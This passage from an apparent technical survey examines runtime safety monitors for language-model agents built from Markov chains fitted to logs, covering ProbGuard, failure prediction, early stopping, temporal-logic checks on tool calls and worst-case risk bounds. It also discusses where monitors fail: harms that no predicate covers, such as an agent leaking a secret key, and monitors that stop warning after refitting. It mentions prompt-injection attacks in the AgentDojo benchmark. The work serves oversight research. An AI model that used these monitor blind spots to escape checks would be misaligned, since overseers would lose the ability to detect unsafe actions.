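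The proposed explanation also has a logical problem, because at a fixed error rate per step, positive correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. If success does fall faster than independence predicts, a rising error rate or harder tasks are better explanations. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, which suggests that some long tasks were hard from the beginning.

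### Testing and reducing the effect of history

An engineer can adapt Sinha and colleagues' method to a real agent by restarting it many times from a saved moment, with the same files and test results each time. Half of the restarts use the full message history, and half use a version without the earlier failed attempts. If the agent's next moves differ between the two groups, the history matters and the state should record something about it. Splitting logged visits by the number of failures can't show this, because difficult tasks also produce more failures.

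Useful predicates might include "more than three failed attempts" or "context more than half full". A hidden Markov model could instead treat confusion as an unobserved condition that makes errors more likely. Unlike a mixture with one fixed type per task, it can capture a condition that changes during a run. But the fitted condition may not correspond to confusion or any other recognisable state, and a monitor has to estimate it from the steps so far.

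Another option is to make the agent fit the model better by keeping only the most recent turns in its context. This improved performance when Sinha and colleagues tried it, but their task was to keep a running total, so the latest total contained everything the agent needed from the past. A coding agent that forgot its earlier attempts might repeat them. The team would also need new logs, since the old ones come from an agent with a longer memory.

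### Changes after the log was collected

Even a small change to an agent can make its fitted probabilities wrong. Khanal and colleagues gave each model a scratchpad for notes, which the program inserted into the prompt at every turn. Kimi K2.5's average score for completed subtasks on the longer tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The change was 0.03 or less for six of the ten models, and none improved.

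Fitted probabilities can also change when the agent doesn't. If the share of unsolvable tasks in the earlier example rises from 50% to 80%, the success rate falls from 50% to 20%, and the fitted probability of success per attempt falls from 16.7% to 5.6%. Someone who saw only these figures might blame the drop on a new language model, although the agent behaves exactly as before on each kind of task.

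The mix of tasks in a log can be misleading from the start. In an early trial, Khanal and colleagues found that three models had used up their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Teams can detect this problem by comparing planned runs with logged runs for each kind of task.

Rerunning a fixed set of reference tasks after every change helps to separate the two causes. If results on these tasks stay the same while results in use get worse, the users or their tasks have probably changed. If both get worse, the cause is more likely to be the agent or its tools. Small changes take many runs to detect. A team needs about 370 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 65% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

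When the task mix changes, the team can keep separate chains for each kind of task and reweight their results. When the agent changes, it needs to refit the transition probabilities. The old counts can still help if the team gives them less weight. Suppose the old agent passed the tests after 150 of 400 visits to "patch, tests fail", and the new one has done so after 10 of 40:

| Treatment of the old counts | Estimated chance of passing next |
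|---|---|
| Keep all 400 visits | 36.4% |
| Reduce them to the weight of 20 visits | 29.2% |
| Discard them | 25.0% |

The reduced weight makes the estimate steadier than 40 visits alone would, without letting the old agent's data dominate it. But the number 20 depends on a judgement about how similar the versions are, and the confidence intervals described earlier don't include the uncertainty in that judgement.

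### Behavior missing from the log

A new combination of predicates has no row in a table of raw frequencies, so the model checker can't calculate anything from it. Smoothing fills the row without adding any information. If a state has no visits and four valid moves, ProbGuard's formula gives each move a probability of 1/4. If one of those moves leads to an unsafe state, the computed risk is 25% per step, which depends only on how many moves the expert listed.

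Clustering can hide the fact that a new step resembles nothing in the log, because a program that assigns every step to the nearest existing cluster will always find a row of transition probabilities for it. The engineer should set a maximum distance and assign any step beyond it to an "unknown" state. A runtime monitor can then report that it has no estimate, instead of using the nearest cluster's estimate.

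Long runs can also contain behavior that is almost absent from short ones. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", moments when the last five tool calls became unusually varied. DeepSeek V3 had them in 4% of short tasks and 19% of the longest, and Kimi K2.5 in 0% and 4%. The label is questionable, because the models with the most flagged runs were also among the most successful. Still, someone who logged only short tasks would have few examples of what happens after these moments.

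A harm that no predicate covers is worse, because nothing in the model shows the omission. Suppose the coding agent copies a secret key into a public file while its patch is failing the tests. The state is "patch, tests fail" both before and after, so the chain records an ordinary repeated step. The kitchen predicates that Wang and colleagues chose cover only the stove, the robot's location and its time away, so the computed risk can't include other harms, such as the robot leaving the front door open. More runs would make the stove estimate more precise but still wouldn't account for the door.

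One warning sign is that new kinds of event keep appearing in the logs. The standard Good–Turing estimate predicts how often this will happen from the number of kinds seen only once. If six kinds of tool call each appear in exactly one of 200 runs, the next run will contain about 6/200, or 0.03, new kinds on average, so the chance that it contains any is at most about 3%. The estimate covers only differences that someone has chosen to count, so people should also read a random sample of complete logs, including those of successful runs.

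### Runs that a monitor has changed

Once a monitor starts to intervene, the agent and the monitor form a new system. Suppose 50 of the coding agent's 200 runs reach a state called "production access", and 20 of those 50 cause damage, so the risk from that state is 40%. The team installs a monitor that warns the agent whenever the computed risk is above 20%. In the next 200 runs, 50 again reach the state, but only five cause damage after the warning.

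If the team refits the chain to the new log, the refitted chain gives a risk of 10%. That is below the threshold, so the monitor stops warning the agent and the actual risk returns to 40%. Pooling the logs only delays this. The first two batches together have 25 cases of damage in 100 visits. After two more batches with warnings, the total is 35 in 200, or 17.5%, and the warnings stop.

Halting runs causes a different problem, because the new log doesn't show how those runs would have ended. If the monitor stops all 50 runs in "production access", counting them as safe makes the estimated risk 0%, and counting them as damage makes it 100%. Neither figure measures how often the agent would have caused damage if the runs had continued. The team also can't tell which halts prevented damage and which were false alarms.

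The remedy is to record each intervention as an action in a Markov decision process. The state "production access" then has a 40% risk under "continue" and a 10% risk under "warn", and later runs with warnings update only the 10% estimate. A warning stays in the agent's context, so it may also change the agent's behavior in other states. A predicate such as "has received a warning" can capture some of this effect, but it adds states to the model.

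If the team always warns the agent, recording the action provides no new data about "continue", and the 40% estimate gradually becomes out of date. The team can collect new outcomes by restarting saved runs without the warning in an isolated copy of the environment, where mistakes do no real damage. If no realistic copy exists, the team must either accept an old estimate or let some real runs continue without the warning, despite the risk.

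Logs that predate the monitor may also contain interventions. Khanal and colleagues' program ended a run when the agent repeated the same tool call with the same arguments three times within six steps. It also sent up to three reminders when a model replied without calling a tool. A chain fitted to those logs describes the models together with these rules. Without the rules, an agent could loop for much longer than the chain predicts.

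### What the remedies cost in data

Most of these remedies divide the same log into smaller parts. The coding agent's 200 runs contain 950 steps in three working states, or about 317 per state. Adding one yes/no predicate each for difficulty, history and version would create up to 24 states, with about 40 visits each on average and far fewer in some. If half of 40 independent visits lead to a certain move, the exact 95% interval for its probability is 34% to 66%.

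State merging can miss important differences. In the example with solvable and unsolvable tasks, the chance of success is 25% on the first attempt and 6% on the sixth. With 200 runs, Alergia would merge those two points, and it would need at least about 1,100 to distinguish them.

Building a separate chain for each task removes all differences between tasks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did this for their 12 vulnerable machines, which took 240 runs. None of the 12 chains gives a probability for a thirteenth machine, so this method helps mainly with tasks that an agent performs repeatedly.

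The choice of remedy should depend on the decision the team has to make. A team that only wants the success rate on an unchanged mix of tasks needs none of these remedies, because it can count successes. For a team deciding when to stop a run, the number of failed attempts is a good first addition to the model. It improves the forecast whether the tasks vary in difficulty or the agent gets worse, so the team doesn't need to know which is true.

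A team deciding whether to clear the agent's context does need to know this, and should use some of its runs to repeat tasks. This makes its estimate of the overall success rate less precise, because the same number of runs covers fewer tasks.

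## Acting on the computed risk

A monitor doesn't need to do any model checking during a run, because PRISM or Storm can compute the probability of staying safe from every state in advance. The monitor stores these probabilities in a table. At each step it checks which predicates hold, looks up the matching state and compares the stored probability with a threshold. If the probability is below the threshold, the monitor can warn a person, add a message to the agent's prompt or stop the run.

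ProbGuard's threshold is the lowest acceptable probability of remaining safe, so a higher threshold is stricter. In one example, a robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The Markov chain gives a 0.86 probability of remaining safe, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds an alert to the prompt. The alert includes the safety rule, the current state, and the risky transition with its computed probability. The agent can still ignore it. Running the calculation at every decision took 430 milliseconds on average, compared with less than 50 for a stored result.

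A chain with few states has few different probabilities, so a small change to a monitor's threshold often has no effect, but one that crosses a probability can affect many runs. The coding agent's chance of eventual success is 65% from "no patch", 72.2% from "patch, tests fail" and 96.3% from "tests pass". A monitor that stops runs below 60% would never stop one, while a threshold of 70% would stop every run before its first step, because they all start in "no patch".

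The same thing can happen with safety. At the start of a task, the chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is roughly the fraction of logged runs that stayed safe. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor therefore intervenes immediately on any task whose logged runs were unsafe much more than 10% of the time. It rejects these tasks before anything that happens during the run can affect the decision.

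### The household experiment

ProbGuard tested its method on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. The agent used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where the model picks its most likely next word instead of sampling. ProbGuard learned a separate chain for each task from 30 traces, then compared two responses to a low safety probability, stopping the run and re-prompting the agent with an alert.

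| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe runs per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0.68 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.60 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.52 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 0.26 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 0.25 |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.29 |

The ratio in the last column helps distinguish a safer agent from one that just does less. Cancelling tasks at random would reduce the number of unsafe runs but leave the ratio at 0.68. Reaching 2.60% unsafe runs this way would require cancelling 94% of tasks, and the agent would complete only about 4%. With ProbGuard's strictest setting, the agent completed 10.42%, so the monitor picked out dangerous runs better than chance.

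Most of the difference between the two strictest stopping rules comes from the agent doing less. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly halved both the unsafe runs and the completed tasks. Re-prompting was far more useful, preventing about 65% of the unsafe runs while keeping about 80% of the completed tasks.

The second figure, 80.4%, is the share of the unmonitored completion rate that remained under monitoring (47.74/59.38), although Dantas and colleagues report it as the completion rate itself. The monitored agent completed 47.74% of its tasks. They also point out that no study in their survey compares ProbGuard with hard enforcement on the same tasks. ProbGuard's developers did compare it with AgentSpec, their earlier system of fixed safety rules, and found that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, but they gave no unsafe rate for AgentSpec.

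The experiment also doesn't compare the monitor with a simpler method. Each chain came from earlier runs of the same task, so a team could have counted the unsafe runs in the log and refused the worst tasks without a chain. This might work well here, because an agent at temperature 0 probably behaves similarly each time it attempts a task. We can't tell from the published averages how much the monitor would add to this method. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model or on tasks missing from the log.

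### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. A false alarm stops a run that would have ended well, and a missed failure lets a bad run continue. If p is the probability of a bad ending, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed failure, then stopping costs (1 − p) × F on average and continuing costs p × M. Stopping is cheaper when

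p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a completed household task is worth $10 and an unsafe run does $20 of damage. A false alarm then costs the $10 task, so the monitor should stop a run when its risk is above 10/30, or 33%. This is the same as a safety threshold of 0.67. We can check this against the measured rates by calculating what 100 tasks would be worth at each setting:

| Response | Value of completed tasks | Damage | Net value |
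|---|---|---|---|
| None | $594 | $813 | −$219 |
| Stop at 0.3 | $490 | $583 | −$94 |
| Stop at 0.5 | $411 | $427 | −$16 |
| Stop at 0.7 | $203 | $104 | $99 |
| Stop at 0.9 | $104 | $52 | $52 |
| Re-prompt at 0.9 | $477 | $281 | $196 |

The best of the four stopping rules is the one closest to 0.67. Re-prompting does even better, because a false alarm often adds only a message and the agent can still finish the task. The formula doesn't apply directly to re-prompting because it assumes that an alarm ends the run.

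If unsafe runs cost enough, no threshold makes the agent worth using. At the strictest setting, the agent completed four tasks for every unsafe run, so it is worth using only if an unsafe run costs less than the value of four completed tasks. If unsafe runs sometimes burn down the house, the robot loses money at every setting in the table, and the team should not deploy it.

The formula requires accurate probabilities. A team that doesn't trust its chain's probabilities can instead choose the threshold from a table like this one, calculated on held-out runs.

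### Warnings before traffic violations

ProbGuard's developers also tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control rules. Apollo contains no language model, so the results are evidence about the monitoring method but not about language-model agents.

They took seven driving scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation and again learned a chain for each. Then they measured the average time between the first warning and the violation. They also ran the monitor on safe drives from six other scenarios to count false alarms.

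| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light, first case | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Red light, second case | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision, first case | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
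| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from the threshold at which the monitor also flagged every safe drive. An alarm that was always on would have given at least as much warning with the same number of false alarms. At the threshold with no false alarms, the warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and three of the seven were shorter than a second. One risk check took about 0.1 seconds, so the 0.01-second warning would usually arrive after the violation, although the developers count all seven as detections.

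A threshold of 0.3 is also hard to justify because it makes the monitor wait until the risk exceeds 70%. That is the right choice only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed violation, and few people would say that about a collision. The low threshold was probably necessary because the computed risks were too high for ordinary driving. The chains came from scenarios chosen because the car broke a rule in them, and in one of these the computed collision risk was 47% even with no other road user to give way to. ProbGuard's developers blame the false alarms mainly on the strictness of the higher thresholds, and partly on estimation error.

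They also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. ProbGuard warned earlier in most scenarios when both used their strictest settings. But with ProbGuard set to 0.3, its only setting without false alarms, REDriver at its strictest setting warned earlier in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include REDriver's false alarms, so we can't tell from it which monitor is better.

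### Ranking runs by their chance of failure

Many monitors predict ordinary failure rather than danger, so that a team can save money by stopping runs that are likely to fail. Researchers usually judge these monitors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random failing run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the runs, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, and a high value doesn't mean that the scores are accurate probabilities.

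The classifier that Cho and colleagues built on their automata had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.94 on held-out runs, including 0.894 on ATBench and 0.799 on SWE-agent.

These scores come from finished runs. For SWE-agent, one of the strongest signs of success was that the run had ended by submitting a patch, which a monitor can detect only when it is too late to save anything. A simpler classifier scored 0.773 on complete SWE-agent runs, 0.726 on the first half of each run, and 0.656 on the first quarter.

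Much simpler predictors also do fairly well. The length of a finished SWE-agent run alone gives an AUROC of 0.659. A few statistics about the sequence of activities, such as its length, variety and repetitiveness, give 0.782 without an automaton. Features from the automaton's states give 0.813 in the same kind of classifier, an improvement of about 0.03. The number of errors alone is probably a weak predictor, because successful runs had errors in 37% of their editing steps, compared with 49% in failed runs.

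### ProbGuard against the automaton classifier

In an appendix, Cho and colleagues compare their classifier with their own implementation of ProbGuard, using the same runs, outcome labels and training-test split for both. These datasets have no expert predicates for ProbGuard to use, so they made each activity a state. They labelled the activities most typical of failed runs "unsafe". A run's risk score was the highest probability, at any point in the run, of reaching an unsafe activity within a set number of steps.

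They tried 20 combinations of settings and reported the best result for each dataset:

| Dataset | ProbGuard version | Automaton classifier |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecoms | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.641 | 0.817 |

The classifier clearly ranks these runs better, but Cho and colleagues' explanations don't fit the design of the comparison. They say ProbGuard's states had too few visits for reliable estimates, but both methods used one state per activity, so the visit counts were nearly the same. They also say ProbGuard gives only a yes-or-no answer, but the score they ranked was a probability.

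A better explanation is that the classifier had more information, since its inputs include error rates and message lengths, while the chain contains only the order of activities. Another of their experiments supports this. When they scored SWE-agent runs by comparing the transition probabilities of successful and failed runs, the AUROC was only 0.626.

The comparison is good evidence against using a chain of tool names to predict failure. It provides little evidence about ProbGuard with expert predicates, which was designed to predict specific dangers. In the household experiment, the four stopping rules correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.63, if we assume that the stopped runs would otherwise have ended in the same proportions as the unmonitored ones. That is close to the mean in this table, though the tasks and the outcome differ.

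### Stopping runs early

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that stops runs that repeat themselves too much. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.904. On average, it stopped runs about a third of the way through.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look because 84.3% of SWE-agent runs fail anyway. A monitor that flagged every run would have an F1 score of 0.914, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed without the monitor. The monitor would stop about 937 runs, including 132 of the 157 successes, reducing the agent's success rate from 16% to about 2.5%.

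On two of the other three datasets, the monitor was no better than stopping runs at random. On SWE-agent, a stricter rule that acts only on extreme repetition caught 11.3% of the failures and stopped no successful runs. The test set contains only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%.

A team can avoid this problem by limiting false alarms directly. It tests the monitor on held-out successful runs and chooses the threshold that catches the most failures while stopping, for example, no more than 5% of the successes. It has to count false alarms over whole runs, because the monitor checks each run many times. Twenty independent checks with a 1% false-alarm rate each would stop 18% of successful runs. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted false alarms among the early rounds of a run, so that a chosen share of successful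 runs, such as 90%, passes all the checks.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) sets such a limit for coding agents. Its monitor is a small language model that reads the issue and the last eight steps, and it waits 20 steps before it can raise an alarm. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens that Qwen3.6-27B used on SWE-bench Verified. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% under the same limit, more than half as much, so any chain built for this purpose should have to beat that rule.

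Another simple baseline, which needs no logs to set up, is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (2026) had language models estimate at each turn whether they could finish within their budget, and stopped the run when a model estimated that it could not. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and the overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

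A high AUROC can come from recognising difficult tasks, which doesn't help an operator decide whether to stop a particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Someone who assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second gets an AUROC of 0.9 without looking at any of the runs. But within each task, all runs have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

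The researchers rebuilt Cho and colleagues' classifier and tested it on SWE-agent runs. On complete runs, its AUROC was 0.806, close to the original 0.799. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 across all tasks and 0.507 when comparing runs of the same task by the same model. On the larger set of 80,036 SWE-agent runs, scoring each run by how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed gave an AUROC of 0.945, higher than any result from the automata.

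They also found that testing a monitor after a fixed percentage of a run gives it information about the run's length, which a live monitor doesn't have. If ten turns are 25% of a run, the run will last 40 turns, and longer runs fail more often. The classifier scored 0.630 on the first 25% of each run, but 0.566 on a similar number of turns chosen without reference to the run's length. The partial-run scores given above for SWE-agent have the same problem, so they are probably too high.

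As runs of the same task progress, it becomes easier to tell which will fail. A separate predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained on SWE-agent reached a within-task AUROC of 0.599 after ten turns and 0.653 after twenty. Failures of weaker models were also easier to predict. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differ in ways other than strength, but this result is a reason to doubt that a monitor tested on an older model will work as well on its successor.

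Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how good a monitor has to be for early stopping to help. They compared stopping runs after five turns with using another model's success rates to choose which tasks to attempt. Stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks, and adding the monitor to task choice gave no detectable improvement. With simulated monitors, early stopping helped only once their within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one.

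These thresholds don't apply to every use of a monitor. In the replay, the tokens saved could go to easier tasks, and the researchers already had good information about which tasks were easy. A company that has to attempt every customer's request can't choose tasks this way. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' savings also came from alarms raised later in the run, when there was more evidence. They trained their monitor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, so that it couldn't rely on the task's difficulty alone.

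### What to do after an alarm

An accurate alarm helps only if the system responds to it well. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested two ways of restarting coding runs stopped by the same alarms. To catch more failures, they allowed the monitor to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch raised the share of solved issues only from 66.6% to 66.8%, so the new successes barely made up for the runs that the monitor had wrongly stopped. The share rose to 71.8% when the new run could also inspect and reuse the old run's code changes.

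Warnings have produced mixed results with recent models. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. The risk predictions came from language models instead of Markov chains. In one condition, the agent could consult a prediction and decide for itself, and in another, the system blocked any action predicted to cause a violation until the agent revised it.

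Optional predictions slightly improved the safety score on the computer tasks for two models and reduced it for the other two. Blocking improved the score for all four, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of them completed fewer tasks. On the household tasks, blocking reduced the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe for three of the four models. With blocking, the agent used about six times as many tokens as it did without monitoring on the computer tasks, and three times as many on the household tasks. A chain with stored probabilities would eliminate most of the tokens used for prediction, but the agent would still have to revise its blocked actions.

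Zhao and colleagues also gave agents deliberately corrupted predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. The agents may have become more careful because they received a warning, whatever it contained. This could explain part of ProbGuard's success with re-prompting, since its developers did not test the same alerts at moments when the computed risk was low.

A team can test whether the timing of alerts matters by dividing runs in an isolated copy of the environment into three groups. One group gets alerts when the chain computes a high risk, another gets the same number of alerts at random moments, and the third gets none. If random alerts prevent as many unsafe runs as risk-based ones, a standing safety reminder in the prompt would probably work as well, without the need for a chain. The third group also keeps the estimates for runs without alerts up to date.

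## When another method answers the question better

A Markov chain fitted to logs needs well-chosen states, enough visits to each of them, and an agent whose behavior roughly satisfies the Markov property. Other methods avoid some or all of these requirements. The right choice depends on the question and on what the team already knows:

| Question | What the team needs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How often do runs succeed, or break a rule? | Independent runs with correct labels | Count the runs |
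| How will an agent without memory do in a known environment? | A finite model of the environment | Query the agent in every reachable state, then use a model checker |
| Did a run make its tool calls in the required order? | A log of every event the rule mentions | Check each trace against temporal logic |
| How risky is this action, if the detectors make mistakes? | Limits on the detectors' error rates | Compute the worst case over all possible dependencies |
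| How unsafe can a small neural network be? | The network and a formal model of its environment | Predicate abstraction |
| What would a larger step budget or a changed tool do? | Logs that pass the tests of fit | Fit a chain |

### Counting outcomes

A team that only wants the overall success rate can count successful runs, since a chain fitted to the same complete runs would return the observed rate. For the coding agent's 130 successes in 200 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval given earlier is, more precisely, 58.0% to 71.6%. The agent would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least 130 times if its true rate were 58.0%, and a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most 130 times if it were 71.6%.

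For k successes in n runs, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Here the distributions are Beta(130, 71) and Beta(131, 70). In Python's SciPy, `binomtest(130, 200).proportion_ci()` calculates both limits.

A team that only needs to know how high the failure rate could be can use a one-sided confidence limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. With 70 failures in 200 runs, the 95% upper limit is about 41%.

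The same calculation works for any yes-or-no fact about a finished run, such as whether the agent deleted a file. It doesn't require defining states or assuming the Markov property, but the runs must be independent, so a team that repeats tasks has to account for the dependence between runs of the same task, as described earlier.

### Querying an agent without memory

When engineers know exactly how the environment works, as in a board game, they don't need logs to estimate its transition probabilities. They can also query the agent in each state to see what it does.

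*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Dennis Gross, Helge Spieker and Arnaud Gotlieb, describes a program that builds a Markov chain from a language model's actions and a model of the environment written in PRISM's language. The program describes the initial state to the language model in a prompt, reads an action from the reply, and looks up which states could follow that action and with what probabilities. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, then passes the chain to the model checker Storm.

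The researchers tested five small open models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- In Taxi, the agent drives on a grid and must not run out of fuel.
- In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.
- In Stock Market, it buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt.

The chains had between 4 and 691 states, and one of the 15 combinations of model and task timed out after five hours. In Taxi, three models were certain to run out of fuel and two never did. In Frozen Lake, four models had a 96% to 98% chance of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In Stock Market, one model had a 15% chance of going bankrupt, and the three others that finished had none.

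The fifth model in Frozen Lake, Mistral 7B, had no chance of falling into a hole, but its chain contained only four states, too few to reach a goal six moves from the start. A policy that always answered "up" would produce a chain of the same size, because the agent would only slide back and forth along the top row. The safety query therefore needs to be paired with a query about success, as it does for a chain fitted to logs.

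The guarantee depends on the agent having no memory. The program queries the language model once per state, which is enough only if the model would give the same answer on every later visit. It would if the prompt contains only the current state and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, which the researchers ensured by fixing the random seeds. If the agent could also read its earlier moves, its answer might depend on how it reached the state. Each move in Frozen Lake has up to three outcomes, so there could be 59,049 histories after ten moves, and a single query per state would cover only one of the histories that lead to that state.

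For queries about eventually reaching a state, some memoryless policy is always as good as the best policy with memory, provided the prompt describes the current state completely. But most tool-using agents read their own history, and nobody has a finite model of everything that can happen in a software project. The method is better suited to a small component that gets a fresh prompt each time, such as one that assigns support requests to departments based on a few form fields.

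Hosted models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) avoids this problem by having the language model write a small neural network, which then makes the decisions. The network never changes, so its results are reproducible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for versions of the same three environments, and in all 18 runs Storm found that the network reached its goal with the highest possible probability. The poor scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what newer models can do, although writing a policy in advance is a different task from choosing each move.

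Storm also found failures that simpler checks would have missed. Two of the six taxi networks always completed two jobs but never a third. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but had no chance of finishing two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on low fuel, which was its safety requirement.

### Checking the order of tool calls

A program can check whether a finished run obeyed LTL rules, such as "No data access without authentication", without estimating any probabilities.

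*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for these rules that extends linear temporal logic with conditions on the arguments and results of tool calls. For example, `G(search → F cite)` means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weight of the rules it obeyed divided by the total weight. A run that breaks a rule of weight 2 and obeys rules of weights 3 and 1 scores 4/6, or 67%.

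In one experiment, seven language models each did 360 runs across 12 kinds of workflow that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the correct order and answer were always known. Every model did worst on order. The models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, but at least 86% of the checks on how often they called each tool.

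A correct answer was not good evidence of a correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks. Qwen3-Next-80B passed the most sequence checks, 69%, but got only 43% of the answers right. Some of the failed checks may be harmless, because the rules came from one reference run per task and another order could sometimes work as well. An expert would have to decide which parts of the order matter.

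The program can also check a tool call before the call runs, but it can't decide every rule at that point. An attempt to read data before authenticating already breaks a rule, but a search without a citation doesn't, because the agent could still add one before the run ends.

Direct checking also requires a log that contains the events the rule refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions direct agents to do harm. A typical rule required an approval before any payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, because the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The payment rule therefore flagged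 every payment, legitimate or not.

A more specific rule worked better because the log recorded which recipients had appeared in earlier account data. The rule flagged only payments to new recipients. On the banking tasks, it reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%.

A temporal-logic formula can be checked against each run, and counting the runs that satisfy it gives a compliance rate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, points out that basic temporal logic can't express a rate itself, such as a limit on false alarms over a rolling period. For the coding agent's two-step deadline, counting the runs in the alternative log gives an exact 95% interval of 68% to 81% for the compliance rate, which excludes the 57% computed from the fitted chain.

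### Allowing for unreliable detectors

The rules so far assume that a program can tell whether each predicate is true. But the value of a predicate such as "this file contains personal data" usually comes from a detector that makes mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate how high the risk of a violation could be, given the probability of each mistake.

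In one example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and file B has a 20% chance. The redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing. Sensitive data leaks if file B contains any, or if file A contains some and the redaction fails.

If these three events are independent, the second route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which raises the 9% to 10%. The two routes might also never occur together, in which case their probabilities add. The risk could then be 30%, and a monitor that assumes independence and blocks actions at 30% risk would wrongly allow this one.

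Treating repeated failures as independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose an agent redacts the same file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time. The chance that both attempts fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but 10% if the tool always misses the same kind of data, because the second attempt then fails whenever the first does.

To find the worst case exactly, a program would consider every combination of true and false facts and look for the probabilities that make a leak most likely. Because n facts have 2^n combinations, this search soon becomes too slow for a live monitor. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. This simplified calculation can overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it.

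The method was tested on 197 traces of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 tool-use traces from ATBench. On Intercode, with risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, it blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the threshold and no others. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of these actions. On ATBench, the method again blocked every action that exceeded the threshold, and at most 2% of its blocks were unnecessary. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

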